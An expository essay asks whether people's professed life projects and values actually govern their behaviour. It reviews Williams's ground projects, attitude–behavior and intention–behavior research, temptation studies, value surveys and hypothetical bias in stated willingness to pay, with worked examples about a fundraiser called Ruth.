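# Do People's Professed Life Projects Govern Their Behavior?

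## What would it mean for a life project to govern someone's behavior?

People often say what their lives are for. A nun says she lives for God, a union organizer for the working class, and a utilitarian philosopher may say that she tries to do whatever produces the most good. A professed commitment is a value, creed or aim that a person sincerely or publicly declares as her own. A life project is a professed commitment broad and lasting enough to give her reasons for choices across much of life, from which job to take to how to spend a free evening.

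A person can declare a life project without being governed by it. Much of what anyone does comes from drives, which are motives such as hunger, status-seeking or attachment that act without the person having chosen or endorsed them. On one view, people take up a project and then shape their conduct to fit it. The rival view is that drives produce most behavior and the project is a flattering description of the result. Few people hold either view without exceptions, so the dispute is mostly about how much behavior projects govern, and in which people and situations.

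Some AI researchers cite people who adopt an ideology and reorganize their lives around it as evidence that a trained AI system could form far-reaching goals of its own. These cases support that inference only if the ideology steers the behavior of the people who profess it.

### Ground projects and personal projects

The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) gave the idea its best-known form. In a 1973 essay on whether immortality would be desirable, he imagined a man deciding whether to go on living. Many of the man's desires, such as wanting coffee or wanting the dishes done, assume that he will be alive, so they give him no reason to go on. A wish to finish a piece of work or to be with his family can give him such a reason. Williams called these desires categorical, and he later called the pursuits that embody them ground projects. Scripter (2024) explains in *Ground Projects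 and the Joy of Living* that Williams thought a person usually has a cluster of ground projects, and that life would lose its meaning only if the person lost all or most of them. Ground projects need not be selfish, and they may demand sacrifice. Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, reads Williams as describing ends so deep in a person's psychology that they "effectively govern her entire existence".

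The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought Williams had the order backward. In his view, only a seriously depressed person needs a project in order to want to live, while everyone else already wants to live and looks for worthwhile projects to avoid boredom. Frankfurt pointed out that we can see a man has a reason to defend himself against an attacker without asking about his projects. Scripter finds a reply in Williams's 1973 essay, where Williams grants that humanity would wither if the drive to stay alive were not stronger than any reasons people see for living. But he argues that someone who seriously asks whether to go on cannot answer by citing the drive alone. Both men could be right, since Frankfurt was explaining what keeps people going and Williams was asking what reasons they could give for going on. Whether a project governs behavior is a question about causes, and Williams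 granted that the drive to stay alive is a stronger cause than the reasons people see for living.

In 1983, the psychologist Brian Little introduced Personal Projects Analysis, a method in which participants list what they are doing or planning to do, usually narrow the list to about ten items, and rate each for such things as importance, difficulty and stress. The items range from "floss regularly" to "help the poor". McGregor and Little (1998), in *Personal Projects, Happiness, and Meaning*, adapted the method for two groups of 146 and 179 university students. Students who thought their projects likely to succeed tended to be happier, while students whose projects fitted their values and sense of self tended to find more meaning in life. Little describes a trade-off between meaning and manageability, since a grand project may be meaningful but frustrating, and a series of small ones may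 go well but feel empty.

The students' ratings of how well a project fitted their values were self-reports. A student who gives "help the poor" a high score has told the researchers how she sees the project, but they would have to find out separately whether she helps anyone. The same limit applies to a later survey by Hill, Coughlan and Mackinnon, *It's the Little Things in Life*, which used Little's method with 327 students and a group of community participants to learn which kinds of project people enjoy.

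Williams never defined a project, but Venkatesh (2022), in *Against commitment*, uses Williams's examples to distinguish projects from other motives and behavior. People are conscious that their projects guide what they do, which is not true of habits. They also approve of their projects, or would if they thought about it, which is not true of many addictions. Williams counted the desire for food as a project, though he denied that it could be a commitment in his strong sense, because even overwhelming hunger does little to define a person's character. But it is simpler to class hunger as a drive. Venkatesh contrasts someone who buys an opera ticket because they enjoy a tune with an opera-lover, who learns the history of the form, follows new productions and defends its value in argument.

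"I am an opera-lover" is also a self-description, and people can say it whether or not they act like one. McGregor and Little draw on theories that treat identity as a story people live by, which helps them organize parts of themselves that might otherwise look inconsistent. Such a story may guide what a person does next. It may also make what she has already done look more consistent, and she could use the same words in both cases.

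### Four tests

A life project governs behavior to the degree that it passes four tests:

1. Difference: the person's conduct would differ without the project.
2. Cost: the project prevails when following it is costly.
3. Extension: the project carries over to new situations.
4. Repair: the person notices lapses and makes up for them.

Suppose Ruth raises money for a housing charity and says that fighting poverty is her life's work. The charity also pays decently, she likes her colleagues, and people admire her for working there. If she would have taken the job for those reasons alone, it is not evidence that her project passes the difference test. Better evidence would come from situations where the project and her other motives favor different choices, such as deciding how much to give when nobody will know.

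Suppose next that a property developer offers Ruth twice her salary to manage the eviction of poor tenants. In a similar case from Williams, George, a chemist, refuses a job in a chemical weapons laboratory, even though his family is suffering from his unemployment and the man who would take his place will do more harm. Williams thought that a committed person ordinarily does not even consider abandoning the project an option, but he allowed for extremes. As Venkatesh notes, George could take the job if someone held a gun to his wife's head and still have been committed all along. The cost test therefore concerns the sacrifices people commonly face, and Ruth does badly on it if a modest raise is enough to move her. Economists use a related idea when they infer a "revealed preference" from what someone chooses.

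But giving way is not always a fault. Venkatesh argues that people depend on one another so heavily that they ought to regard their projects as dispensable. If Ruth left the charity to nurse her brother, her project would have given way to a competing demand, and many people would think better of her for it. The test measures how much force a project has, which doesn't settle how much it should have.

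Then Ruth inherits an apartment and lets it out. The extension test is whether her life's work has any bearing on the rent she charges or the tenants she accepts. A monthly transfer to charity that she set up ten years ago could continue out of habit without her ever considering whether her life's work should affect these choices. If the project governed her behavior, she would consider it, even if she then decided to charge the market rate.

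Finally, the transfer stops when Ruth changes banks, and she finds out eight months later. She might restart it and pay the missing months, or she might decide that her job is contribution enough, which could be reasonable. One such decision proves little. But if she responds to every lapse by reinterpreting what the commitment requires, and never by changing what she does, then she is adjusting the commitment to fit her behavior.

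If Ruth turns the developer down and restarts the transfer, but never connects the apartment with poverty, then her project governs her career and her giving but not her property. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the project governs her behavior would leave out that difference.

Hunger passes all four tests: people would act differently without it, give up a great deal to satisfy it, feel it in every new situation and make up for missed meals. So the tests show how much control a motive has, but a motive is a project only if the person endorses it. The difference test is the hardest to run, because nobody can observe how Ruth would have behaved if she had never taken up the cause. Researchers can compare people who profess a commitment with people who do not, but the two groups may have differed beforehand, and researchers cannot assign life projects at random.

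### Why words and deeds come apart

Suppose Ruth said she would give $2,000 to a hunger charity this year but spent the money on a trip. At least six explanations are possible.

| Cause of the gap | What happened | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Ruth never meant to give and wanted to impress people | She gives only when others are watching |
| Weakness | She meant to give, and the trip was too tempting | She regrets it and welcomes ways of tying her own hands |
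| Forgetting | The pledge slipped her mind | A reminder is enough to make her give |
| Vague commitment | "Fighting poverty" never settled how much she owed, or when | She cannot name anything that would have counted as failing |
| Competing commitment | She took her dying father to see his birthplace | Family wins in other conflicts of the same kind |
| Only a story | The commitment described how she likes to see herself | Her conduct is the same whether or not the commitment comes to mind |

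If Ruth is lying, or if her project is a story with nothing behind it, the project never governed her behavior. In the other cases, it may govern her behavior part of the time, or be outweighed by something she cares about more. One recorded act isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but an experiment that changes one thing, such as adding a reminder, an audience or a price, can begin to distinguish them.

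Richard Hare, who taught Williams at Oxford, had a stricter view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Hare held that a genuine moral commitment overrides other motives, so someone who professes one and acts against it is either irrational or never fully accepted it. This is reasonable, since people can easily profess commitments they don't hold. But anyone who decides that every believer or activist who falls short never fully accepted the commitment will conclude that genuine commitments always govern behavior, because they have excluded every failure. To find out how far professed commitments govern behavior, researchers have to measure what people profess and what they do separately, without assuming that the two match.

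### Reading the numbers

Much of the evidence comes from groups of people, and researchers report it as effect sizes. A correlation, r, measures how well one variable predicts another, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Cohen's d measures the difference between two group averages in units of the pooled standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within the groups. Hedges's g is d with a correction for small samples. When the two groups are equal in size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²), so r = .10 corresponds to a d of about 0.20 and r = .30 to about 0.63.

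To see how big a correlation of .10 is, suppose that 100 people say they care a lot about poverty, 100 say they care little, and exactly half of the 200 gave money to a poverty charity last year. If caring and giving were unrelated, each group would have 50 givers. A rule of thumb from the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin converts a correlation into a split by multiplying it by 100, halving the result and adding 50. For a correlation of .10, that gives 55 givers among those who care a lot and 45 among those who care little.

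| | Gave | Did not give | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care a lot | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Care little | 45 | 55 | 100 |

With a correlation of r = .10, someone guessing who gave from what people said would be right 55 times in a hundred, compared with 50 by chance. That figure is exact when both variables are yes-or-no and split evenly, as here. If researchers instead correlate two sets of normally distributed scores and then split each at the median, r = .10 corresponds to about 53 correct guesses in a hundred.

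Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, warn against dismissing a correlation of .10. They put the correlation between taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose at .11, and between height and weight among American adults at .44. In one review of 708 pooled correlations from social and personality psychology, the average was .19. Funder and Ozer regard .10 as small for any single event but potentially important over many, and a reported .40 or more as likely to be a gross overestimate. A commitment that slightly influenced each of Ruth's choices in the same direction could lead to a different life over time, but a study of one choice cannot show that it does. A correlation of .10 across a group also cannot show whether commitments influence everyone a little or a few people a lot.

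Some writers square the correlation r and report the "variance explained", which turns .10 into only 1 percent. Funder and Ozer think this is misleading, and they use a borrowed coin game to explain why. A player flips a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The correlation with her winnings is .45 for the nickel and .89 for the dime, a ratio of one to two that matches the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 percent, which makes the dime seem to matter four times as much as the nickel.

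A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average, usually giving more weight to the larger ones. Studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, so the average comes out too high. This is called publication bias. With 60 participants, for example, a correlation has to reach about .25 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation is .10 and journals print only significant results, nearly every published study of that size will report an effect at least two and a half times the true value, and averaging them will not correct the error.

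Preregistered replication is the main remedy. Researchers repeat an earlier study, often with many more participants, and publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data, which makes a null result harder to bury or explain away. When a large preregistered replication finds a much smaller effect than the meta-analysis did, the replication usually gives the better estimate, at least for the procedure and population it tested.

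## How well do stated attitudes and intentions predict what people do?

*Attitudes vs. Actions* (Fetter-Vorm, 2017), a comic strip, retells a tour of the United States that the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere began in 1931 with two Chinese students. Prejudice against Asians was widespread, so the students had reason to expect frequent refusals. The group visited 251 hotels, restaurants and similar establishments, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to all of them asking whether they would "accept members of the Chinese race as guests". Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

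LaPiere's 1934 result is weak evidence that attitudes have little to do with behavior, though people often cite it to show that. About half the establishments never answered the letter, and the psychologist Ronald Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the person who answered may not have been the person who served the couple. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that most readers have also mistaken LaPiere's purpose. He took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and he wanted to warn other researchers that a questionnaire may fail to measure that tendency.

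*The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues, 2021) reports that Howerton and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2012. Bed and breakfasts were more likely to decline or ignore an emailed honeymoon request from a man with a male partner than from a man with a female partner. When the researchers telephoned a different set of bed and breakfasts, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. It may be harder to refuse someone in conversation.

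A 1937 study by Stephen Corey avoided Dillehay's objection by comparing the same people's attitudes and behavior. Corey measured college students' attitudes toward cheating, then let them score their own tests. Their attitudes had almost no correlation with how much they cheated. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed 42 such studies, by Frymier's count in a textbook chapter, with correlations from about zero to .60. Wicker wrote that the correlations were "rarely above .30, and often are near zero". He found little evidence that people have stable underlying attitudes that shape both what they say and what they do.

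### Matching the question to the act

Later researchers pooled many more studies. In *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, Conner and Norman (2025) cite classic reviews, including Stephen Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis, that together suggest a correlation of roughly .30 between attitudes and behavior. They also found a correlation of .30 across 426 studies that measured attitudes before behavior. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?*, Wallace, Paulson and colleagues (2005) found an average correlation of .41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure, and a lower one when either difficulty or pressure was high. So the figure Wicker treated as a rough ceiling is closer to the average. By Rosenthal and Rubin's rule of thumb, a correlation of .30 means predicting behavior correctly about 65 times in a hundred.

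Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts an act well only if researchers measure both at the same level of specificity, which explained why so many early studies had found little connection between the two. A woman who says "I care about the environment" might still drive to work on Monday, because the bus takes ninety minutes or because she prefers to cut her emissions by not flying. If she says "I will take the bus on Monday", she has probably already considered the timetable. Her second statement predicts what she will do on Monday much better, though we learn much less about her from it.

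Two studies from around the time of Wicker's review fit this account. When Thomas Ostrom compared people's general attitudes toward the church with whether they attended, gave money or meditated, the median correlation was .19. Kothandapani asked specifically about using birth control, and the median correlation with contraceptive use was .68. The studies differed in other ways, so specificity may not explain the whole gap.

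A general attitude can predict a pattern of behavior. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen measured attitudes toward religion and asked participants which of 100 religious behaviors they performed. The attitudes were usually poor predictors of any one behavior, but they correlated at .61 to .71 with the total number each person performed. A measure of one behavior, such as giving money, may miss believers who act on their attitude in other ways, such as organizing the church picnic.

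If an attitude correlates at r with each of n behaviors, and the behaviors correlate with one another at an average of ρ, the attitude's correlation with their total is r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With made-up values of r = .20 and ρ = .08, the attitude correlates at .20 with one behavior, .48 with the total of ten and .67 with the total of a hundred. The correlation rises because the other influences on each act, such as a headache or a free evening, partly cancel out in the total.

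The effects of a life project should also appear more in a pattern of conduct than in any single choice. The religion study is therefore better evidence for projects than a study that predicts whether someone will take the bus on Monday, because that prediction can be correct even if the person's reasons have nothing to do with the environment. But participants in the religion study reported their own behavior, and people may overstate how religiously they behave. A religious upbringing could also have produced both the attitude and the habits.

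Attitudes also predict behavior better when people have something at stake. Sivacek and Crano asked students for their opinions of a proposed graduation exam, then recorded whether they signed a petition against it and how much help they offered the campaign. Attitudes correlated at .53 with a combined measure of these actions among the third of students whom the exam would affect least, and at .82 among the third whom it would affect most. This result counts against the view that principles move people, because the students acted most consistently on their opinions when doing so also served their own interests.

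### From intention to action

Intentions are closer to action than attitudes are, and they predict it better. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined ten earlier meta-analyses covering 422 studies and found an average correlation of .53 between intentions and behavior. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) starts from this result. McDermott (2016) reports it as 28 percent of the variance, which makes it sound weaker than it is. Conner and Norman's newer figure, from 465 studies, is .42.

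Sheeran and Sheina Orbell sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did, to see which people account for the gap between intention and behavior. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) use the same scheme in *Implementation intentions*.

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | Inclined actor | Inclined abstainer |
| Did not intend to act | Disinclined actor | Disinclined abstainer |

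Most of the gap between intentions and behavior comes from inclined abstainers, who meant to act and didn't. Far fewer people do something they had no intention of doing, at least in this research, which mostly concerns effortful things such as exercising or attending a medical screening. Someone who says she won't volunteer probably won't, but someone who says she will is less certain to follow through.

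Not everyone who fails to act on an intention was halfhearted about it. Conner and Norman describe evidence that intentions predict health behavior less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because they lack the time and money to reach the same goals. Some intentions also change before people have a chance to act. In a study by Conner and Godin, the correlation between intention and behavior was .60 for people whose intentions were relatively stable and .27 for people whose intentions were less stable.

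None of this shows that intentions cause behavior. People who already run every morning will say they intend to run, and will probably keep running. When researchers control for past behavior, the correlation between intention and behavior in Conner and Norman's tally falls from .42 to .22.

Experiments give a better answer. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 studies that randomly assigned some participants to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions, then compared their later behavior with a control group's. The treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behavior by d = 0.36. If half of all participants acted, a d of 0.36 would mean that about 59% of the treated group did, compared with 41% of the control group.

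Later reviews of health behavior found the same shortfall. Ryan Rhodes and Lira Dickau looked at physical activity, and McDermott looked at both physical activity and healthy eating.

| Review | Experiments | Change in intentions (d) | Change in behavior (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Even these figures may overstate the effect of intentions on behavior. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 studies in which the treatment barely changed intentions (d = 0.07), and behavior still changed by 0.20. A treatment can affect behavior in other ways, for example by making people more confident that they can succeed. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behavior more, with a correlation of .57. Strengthening an intention therefore does seem to change what people do, but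 noticeably less than it changes what they plan to do.

### Plans, habits and temptations

People who intend to act but don't, known as inclined abstainers, may forget, miss their chance or give in to something more attractive. An implementation intention is meant to help with all of these by settling in advance when, where and how to act. It takes the form "if X happens, then I will do Y", such as "if I get paid, then I will transfer $50 to the food bank before I buy anything". In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests and found that such plans improved goal achievement (d = 0.65).

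Publication bias may have inflated that average. A later synthesis of 642 tests found effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the outcome, so the earlier figure is near the top of the range. The effects were larger when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. That makes sense if plans mainly help people do what they already want to do, and it suggests that many who fail without a plan were sincere about their goal.

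Habits also explain why people act without consulting their goals. In *Habit and intention in everyday life*, Ouellette and Wood (1998) combined earlier research with a study of their own and concluded that well-practiced behavior in a stable setting becomes automatic, so how often a person has done something directly predicts whether she will do it again. Intentions matter more when the behavior is new or difficult, or the setting is unstable. A life project might therefore have its greatest influence when someone moves to a new city or starts a new job, and little influence on daily routine. But people can form a habit because of a project, and a study of the habit alone would miss that.

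*Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) gave beepers to 205 adults for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. Participants reported how strong each desire was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it. This method, called experience sampling, relies less on memory than a survey at the end of the week would.

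*Yielding to temptation*, in the magazine In-Mind, summarizes a study in which people felt some desire during about half of their waking time, about a third of the desires conflicted with another goal, and people gave in in about one conflict in six. The supplement to *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist* (Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister, 2012) breaks the study's results down by type of desire. Participants tried to resist 44 percent of their desires to eat, but ate anyway in 22 percent of those cases. They tried to resist 61 percent of their desires to sleep and gave in 15 percent of the time. For both eating and sleeping, participants tried to resist and failed with roughly one desire in ten.

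On these numbers, people who try to resist a desire usually succeed, which is some evidence against the view that drives produce most behavior. But participants decided for themselves whether a desire conflicted with a goal, so someone who never connected a second dessert with her diet had no conflict to report. People may also have underreported their failures. And some of the resistance may have served another drive. Desires caused the most conflict at work, according to the British Psychological Society's digest of the study, and an employee who fights off sleep at her desk may mainly be afraid of her manager. People were also more likely to give in when others around them were indulging.

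### Basic values

Diets and bus rides are much narrower than life projects. The large surveys that come closest to measuring life projects are probably those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which ask people how important ten broad values are to them, such as tradition, power, benevolence (the welfare of people close to them) and universalism (the welfare of everyone, and of nature). *Values and Behavior* (Bardi and Schwartz, 2003) compared these ratings with everyday behaviors that express each value. Tradition and stimulation were strongly related to behavior. Universalism, power, hedonism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and benevolence, achievement, security and conformity only marginally.

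People who prize benevolence barely differ from others in how benevolently they behave. One likely reason is that almost everyone is under pressure to help friends and family, whatever their values, whereas few people are under pressure to seek thrills. Wallace and colleagues found that social pressure weakens the link between attitudes and behavior, which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, many people are kind for reasons other than a commitment to kindness.

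Averages may also understate how strongly values relate to behavior among the people who care most about them. Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, estimated the relation separately at different levels of a value's importance and found that it was stronger among people who rated the value highly, as one would expect if values govern the behavior of a committed minority and have little effect on everyone else.

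The newer studies are large and broadly agree. *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules* combines a meta-analysis of attitudes with studies of behavior in the laboratory and in real life, covering 16 samples and 107,087 people in all. People who valued power and achievement more tended toward unethical conduct, while those who put more value on the welfare of others, or on tradition and security, tended away from it. In *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours*, Joyal-Desmarais (2024) found that, among 176,216 people in 78 countries, those with more concern for others generally reported more helpful and less harmful attitudes and behavior.

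However, size does not remove a weakness that studies share. Lee and colleagues, like many researchers in this area, relied on people's own reports of what they do. Someone who thinks of herself as generous can easily tick "often" beside an item about helping others, since the answer requires no sacrifice. The correlation then partly measures how consistently people describe themselves. Asking people to spend their own money is a harder test, and economists have found that people often promise to pay more than they do, a difference known as hypothetical bias.

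## Do people pay for what they say they value?

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed a way to study preferences without asking anyone about them. Economists had explained purchases by the satisfaction people get from goods, which nobody can observe. Samuelson instead used prices and what people bought at them. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, an observer can infer that she prefers the one she bought. This is her revealed preference, while her stated preference is what she says she would choose or value.

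Samuelson's approach rests on a consistency condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she should never buy B when she can afford A. A basket counts as affordable if it costs no more than she spent.

Suppose Ruth, the fundraiser who says fighting poverty is her life's work, buys four bags of coffee a month. Some are certified as fair trade, a scheme meant to guarantee growers a minimum price.

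| | Fair-trade, per bag | Ordinary, per bag | Cost of 3 fair-trade and 1 ordinary | Cost of 1 fair-trade and 3 ordinary | Ruth buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8 | $5 | $29 | $23 | 3 fair-trade, 1 ordinary |
| April | $4 | $5 | $17 | $19 | 1 fair-trade, 3 ordinary |

In March Ruth pays extra for the basket with more fair-trade coffee. In April the shop halves the fair-trade price, and she switches to the other basket, although her March basket would now cost $2 less than the one she buys. No fixed ranking of the two baskets explains both purchases, so she has violated the axiom. If the fair-trade price had risen to $12 instead, the same switch would have been consistent with the axiom, because her March basket would have cost $41 and she would have spent only $27.

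The axiom assumes that tastes stay the same, but Ruth may have had a guest in April who disliked the fair-trade coffee. A shopper who always buys the cheapest coffee satisfies the axiom, whatever she says about growers, and so does one who buys fair-trade coffee only for the taste. Purchases can therefore show whether a stable ranking could explain what someone does, but not why she ranks things that way. Philosophers disagree about whether choices or words are the better guide to a person's real goals.

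### Comparing promises with payments

Clean rivers and the survival of species aren't sold in markets, so economists usually have to estimate their value by asking people what they would pay. To check whether such answers are accurate, economists compare them with real payments for something they can provide. One group answers a hypothetical question about a purchase or donation, and a matched group answers the same question with real money. The difference between the groups' answers measures the hypothetical bias.

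Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 people into two groups of 100 and asks each person whether she would give $20 to protect a wetland. In one group the question is hypothetical, and 60 people say yes, for an average of $12. In the other group, anyone who says yes has to hand over the money, and 40 people say yes, for an average of $8. Dividing $12 by $8 gives a calibration factor of 1.5, so the hypothetical answers overstated real giving by 50 percent. If people in a later survey say they would pay $30 on average to protect a forest, the researcher might divide by 1.5 and estimate that they would actually pay $20. But that assumes people exaggerate as much about forests as about wetlands.

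In this example, about 20 people in the hypothetical group said yes but would not have paid. The researcher cannot tell which 20, since nobody answered both questions. Some experiments ask the same people both questions, but they may then pay just to be consistent with their earlier answer.

Even when the payment is real, a participant who is asked for the most she would pay and then charged that amount has a reason to name a lower figure. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a lottery that removes this incentive. The participant names her maximum, and the researcher draws a price at random. If the price is at or below her maximum, she must buy at that price. Otherwise she cannot buy. Suppose a mug is worth $8 to her. If she says $12 and the price drawn is $10, she has to overpay. If she says $5 and the price drawn is $6, she misses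 a bargain, so her best strategy is to say $8.

### How large is the gap?

List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled 29 experiments and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about three. Later reviews found a smaller gap. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, included only studies that measured stated and actual payments in the same way. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, used a much larger set of studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt covered only consumer products and services.

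| Review | Evidence | Stated value divided by amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 studies | About 3 on average |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | Mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 studies, 462 comparisons | Mean 2.11, median 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21 on average |

The mean is much higher than the median because a few experiments produced very large ratios. The ten largest ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data average 10.3, and the other 73 average 1.54. List and Gallet had also included studies of how much money people would accept to give something up. Two of those comparisons came from one experiment and had ratios at least 17 times the average of the others.

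Schmidt and Bijmolt excluded two extreme results, including one in which people said they would pay $109 for something and paid $12. They also averaged the logarithms of the ratios of stated to actual payments, which gives extreme values less weight. For ratios of 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3. They found no sign of publication bias. In 16 of their 115 comparisons, people said they would pay less than they actually paid.

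The median better reflects an ordinary case, so people typically overstate what they would pay by roughly 20 to 40 percent. This modest exaggeration doesn't support the view that stated values are unrelated to behavior. But these figures compare group averages, which can look accurate even if many individuals overstate and others understate.

Murphy and colleagues found that the gap between stated and actual payments grew with the stated amount. Their simplest model predicts that people who say they would pay about $7 actually pay $3.89, and that people who say about $27 pay $10.24. This looks like evidence that people live up to their stated commitments less as the cost rises, but part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because exaggeration itself raises the stated value in an experiment.

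### What makes people exaggerate more?

Researchers disagree about most of the likely causes of exaggeration. List and Gallet found less of it for private goods, such as food, than for public goods, such as a nature reserve. Atozou and colleagues found no significant difference, with median ratios of 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. They also cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Foster and Burrows that found more exaggeration for private goods. Murphy and colleagues found more exaggeration in studies of students, but could not tell whether the students or the classroom setting caused it. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less among students.

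Findings also conflict on which question format leads to less exaggeration. In Murphy and colleagues' data, people exaggerated less when they chose among options than when they named a price. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that inferring a price from choices among products overstated real payments by about 10 percent more than asking people directly.

Familiarity may explain some of the variation. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias* (2012) reports that models of the bias improve substantially when they account for how familiar the task is and what cues surround it. Consistent with this, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that people asked directly will overstate what they would pay by 9 percent for convenience goods and by 28 percent for specialty goods, which take more effort to find and compare. Most people know roughly what they would pay for milk, but many professed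 commitments concern things people have never had to put a price on, such as the survival of a bird species.

The experiments most relevant to professed values compare goods with and without a moral side. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) describes two such experiments by Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter. Hypothetical and real choices differed significantly in the experiment about contributing to a wildlife campaign, but not in the one about a voucher for the participants themselves. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter suggest that people enjoy seeing themselves as good, and a hypothetical donation lets them do so for free.

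If they are right, people may exaggerate most about the values they are proudest of. Real donations in experiments could be inflated too, since giving money to wildlife also makes people feel good about themselves, and the measured gap would then be too small. But people may also pay less for a public good than it is worth to them, because someone who wants a wetland protected may hope that others will pay for it. So a person who says the wetland is worth $20 to her and gives nothing may be telling the truth.

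### Getting more accurate answers

The simplest remedy is a "cheap talk" script, which warns people before they answer that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that these scripts lowered stated values by about 20 percent on average. In the wetland example, a 20 percent cut would lower the average from $12 to $9.60, still more than the $8 people actually gave.

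In a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks people who said yes how sure they are, and counts the unsure ones as no. If 20 of the 60 people who promised $20 for the wetland admitted they were unsure, the remaining 40 would match the number who paid. Real cases rarely match so exactly. Atozou and colleagues estimated that certainty follow-ups cut the ratio of stated to paid values by about 47 percent, and cheap talk by about 25 percent. A 47 percent cut would lower a typical ratio of 1.5 to about 0.8, so the correction could go too far and leave stated values below what people paid.

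Researchers can also give people's answers real consequences. Christian Vossler and colleagues concluded from field experiments on public goods that people answer hypothetical questions truthfully if they think their answers have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Other researchers ask participants to swear an oath to answer honestly. In the second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, Haghani and colleagues list oaths among 14 remedies and conclude that the remedies reduce the bias overall, but with varying results.

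The best evidence that remedies work comes from studies that tested the same question with and without one. Murphy and colleagues found nine such studies, and the average ratio was lower with the remedy in all of them. The median ratio across the nine was 2.66 without a remedy and 1.18 with one.

The success of these remedies also suggests why people exaggerate. Someone who lowers her answer after a warning, or admits she isn't sure, was probably sincere the first time. She was probably telling the researcher that she cared about wetlands, when the question was what she would give up for them. A person may likewise describe a life project sincerely without having worked out what she would have to give up for it.

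### When stated choices predict real ones

Stated choices are sometimes accurate. In a 1987 study by Mark Dickie, Ann Fisher and Shelby Gerking, the values people put on pints of strawberries in a hypothetical survey were consistent with what people actually paid for them. This result is disputed, since Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström later reexamined the data and calculated that stated values exceeded actual ones by 58 percent on average. Richard Carson and colleagues found a correlation of .89 between stated values and estimates based on behavior, such as how far people travel to visit a park. But a high correlation shows only that the two rise and fall together, and it would be perfect even if everyone stated double their real value.

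Haghani and colleagues found that stated choices about health care often differ little from real ones, while stated choices about consumer goods and transport usually show substantial bias. They also found that many studies overstate how much people would pay in total, or how many would buy, but accurately measure how people trade one feature against another. Similarly, in a study of beach visits, John Whitehead and colleagues found that survey answers gave reliable estimates of how visitors respond to cost but a biased estimate of how many trips they would make.

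People seem to describe their priorities more accurately than the strength of their commitment. If a donor says she cares more about hunger than about museums, that is probably a good guide to how she would divide $100 between them. Her estimate of how much she will give in total deserves more suspicion.

### Ethical shopping

Surveys often find that most shoppers say they prefer ethically certified products and would pay more for them. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested this in 2015 with an experiment in 26 stores of a large American grocery chain. They put a fair-trade label on the two best-selling bulk coffees in some stores and a generic label in others. Sales were almost 10 percent higher with the fair-trade label. When they raised the price of the more expensive labeled coffee by 8 percent, its sales held steady, but a 9 percent increase on the cheaper one reduced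 its sales by 30 percent.

The label changed what some people bought, so concern for growers passes the difference test for those shoppers. The result of the cost test is mixed, because buyers of the cheaper coffee were much less willing to pay extra. We can't compare the 10 percent rise directly with the majority who say they prefer ethical products, because people who already bought the coffee couldn't show their approval by switching to it. Shoppers in a store have less reason to impress a researcher than laboratory participants do, so their purchases are better evidence of what they do when nobody is checking.

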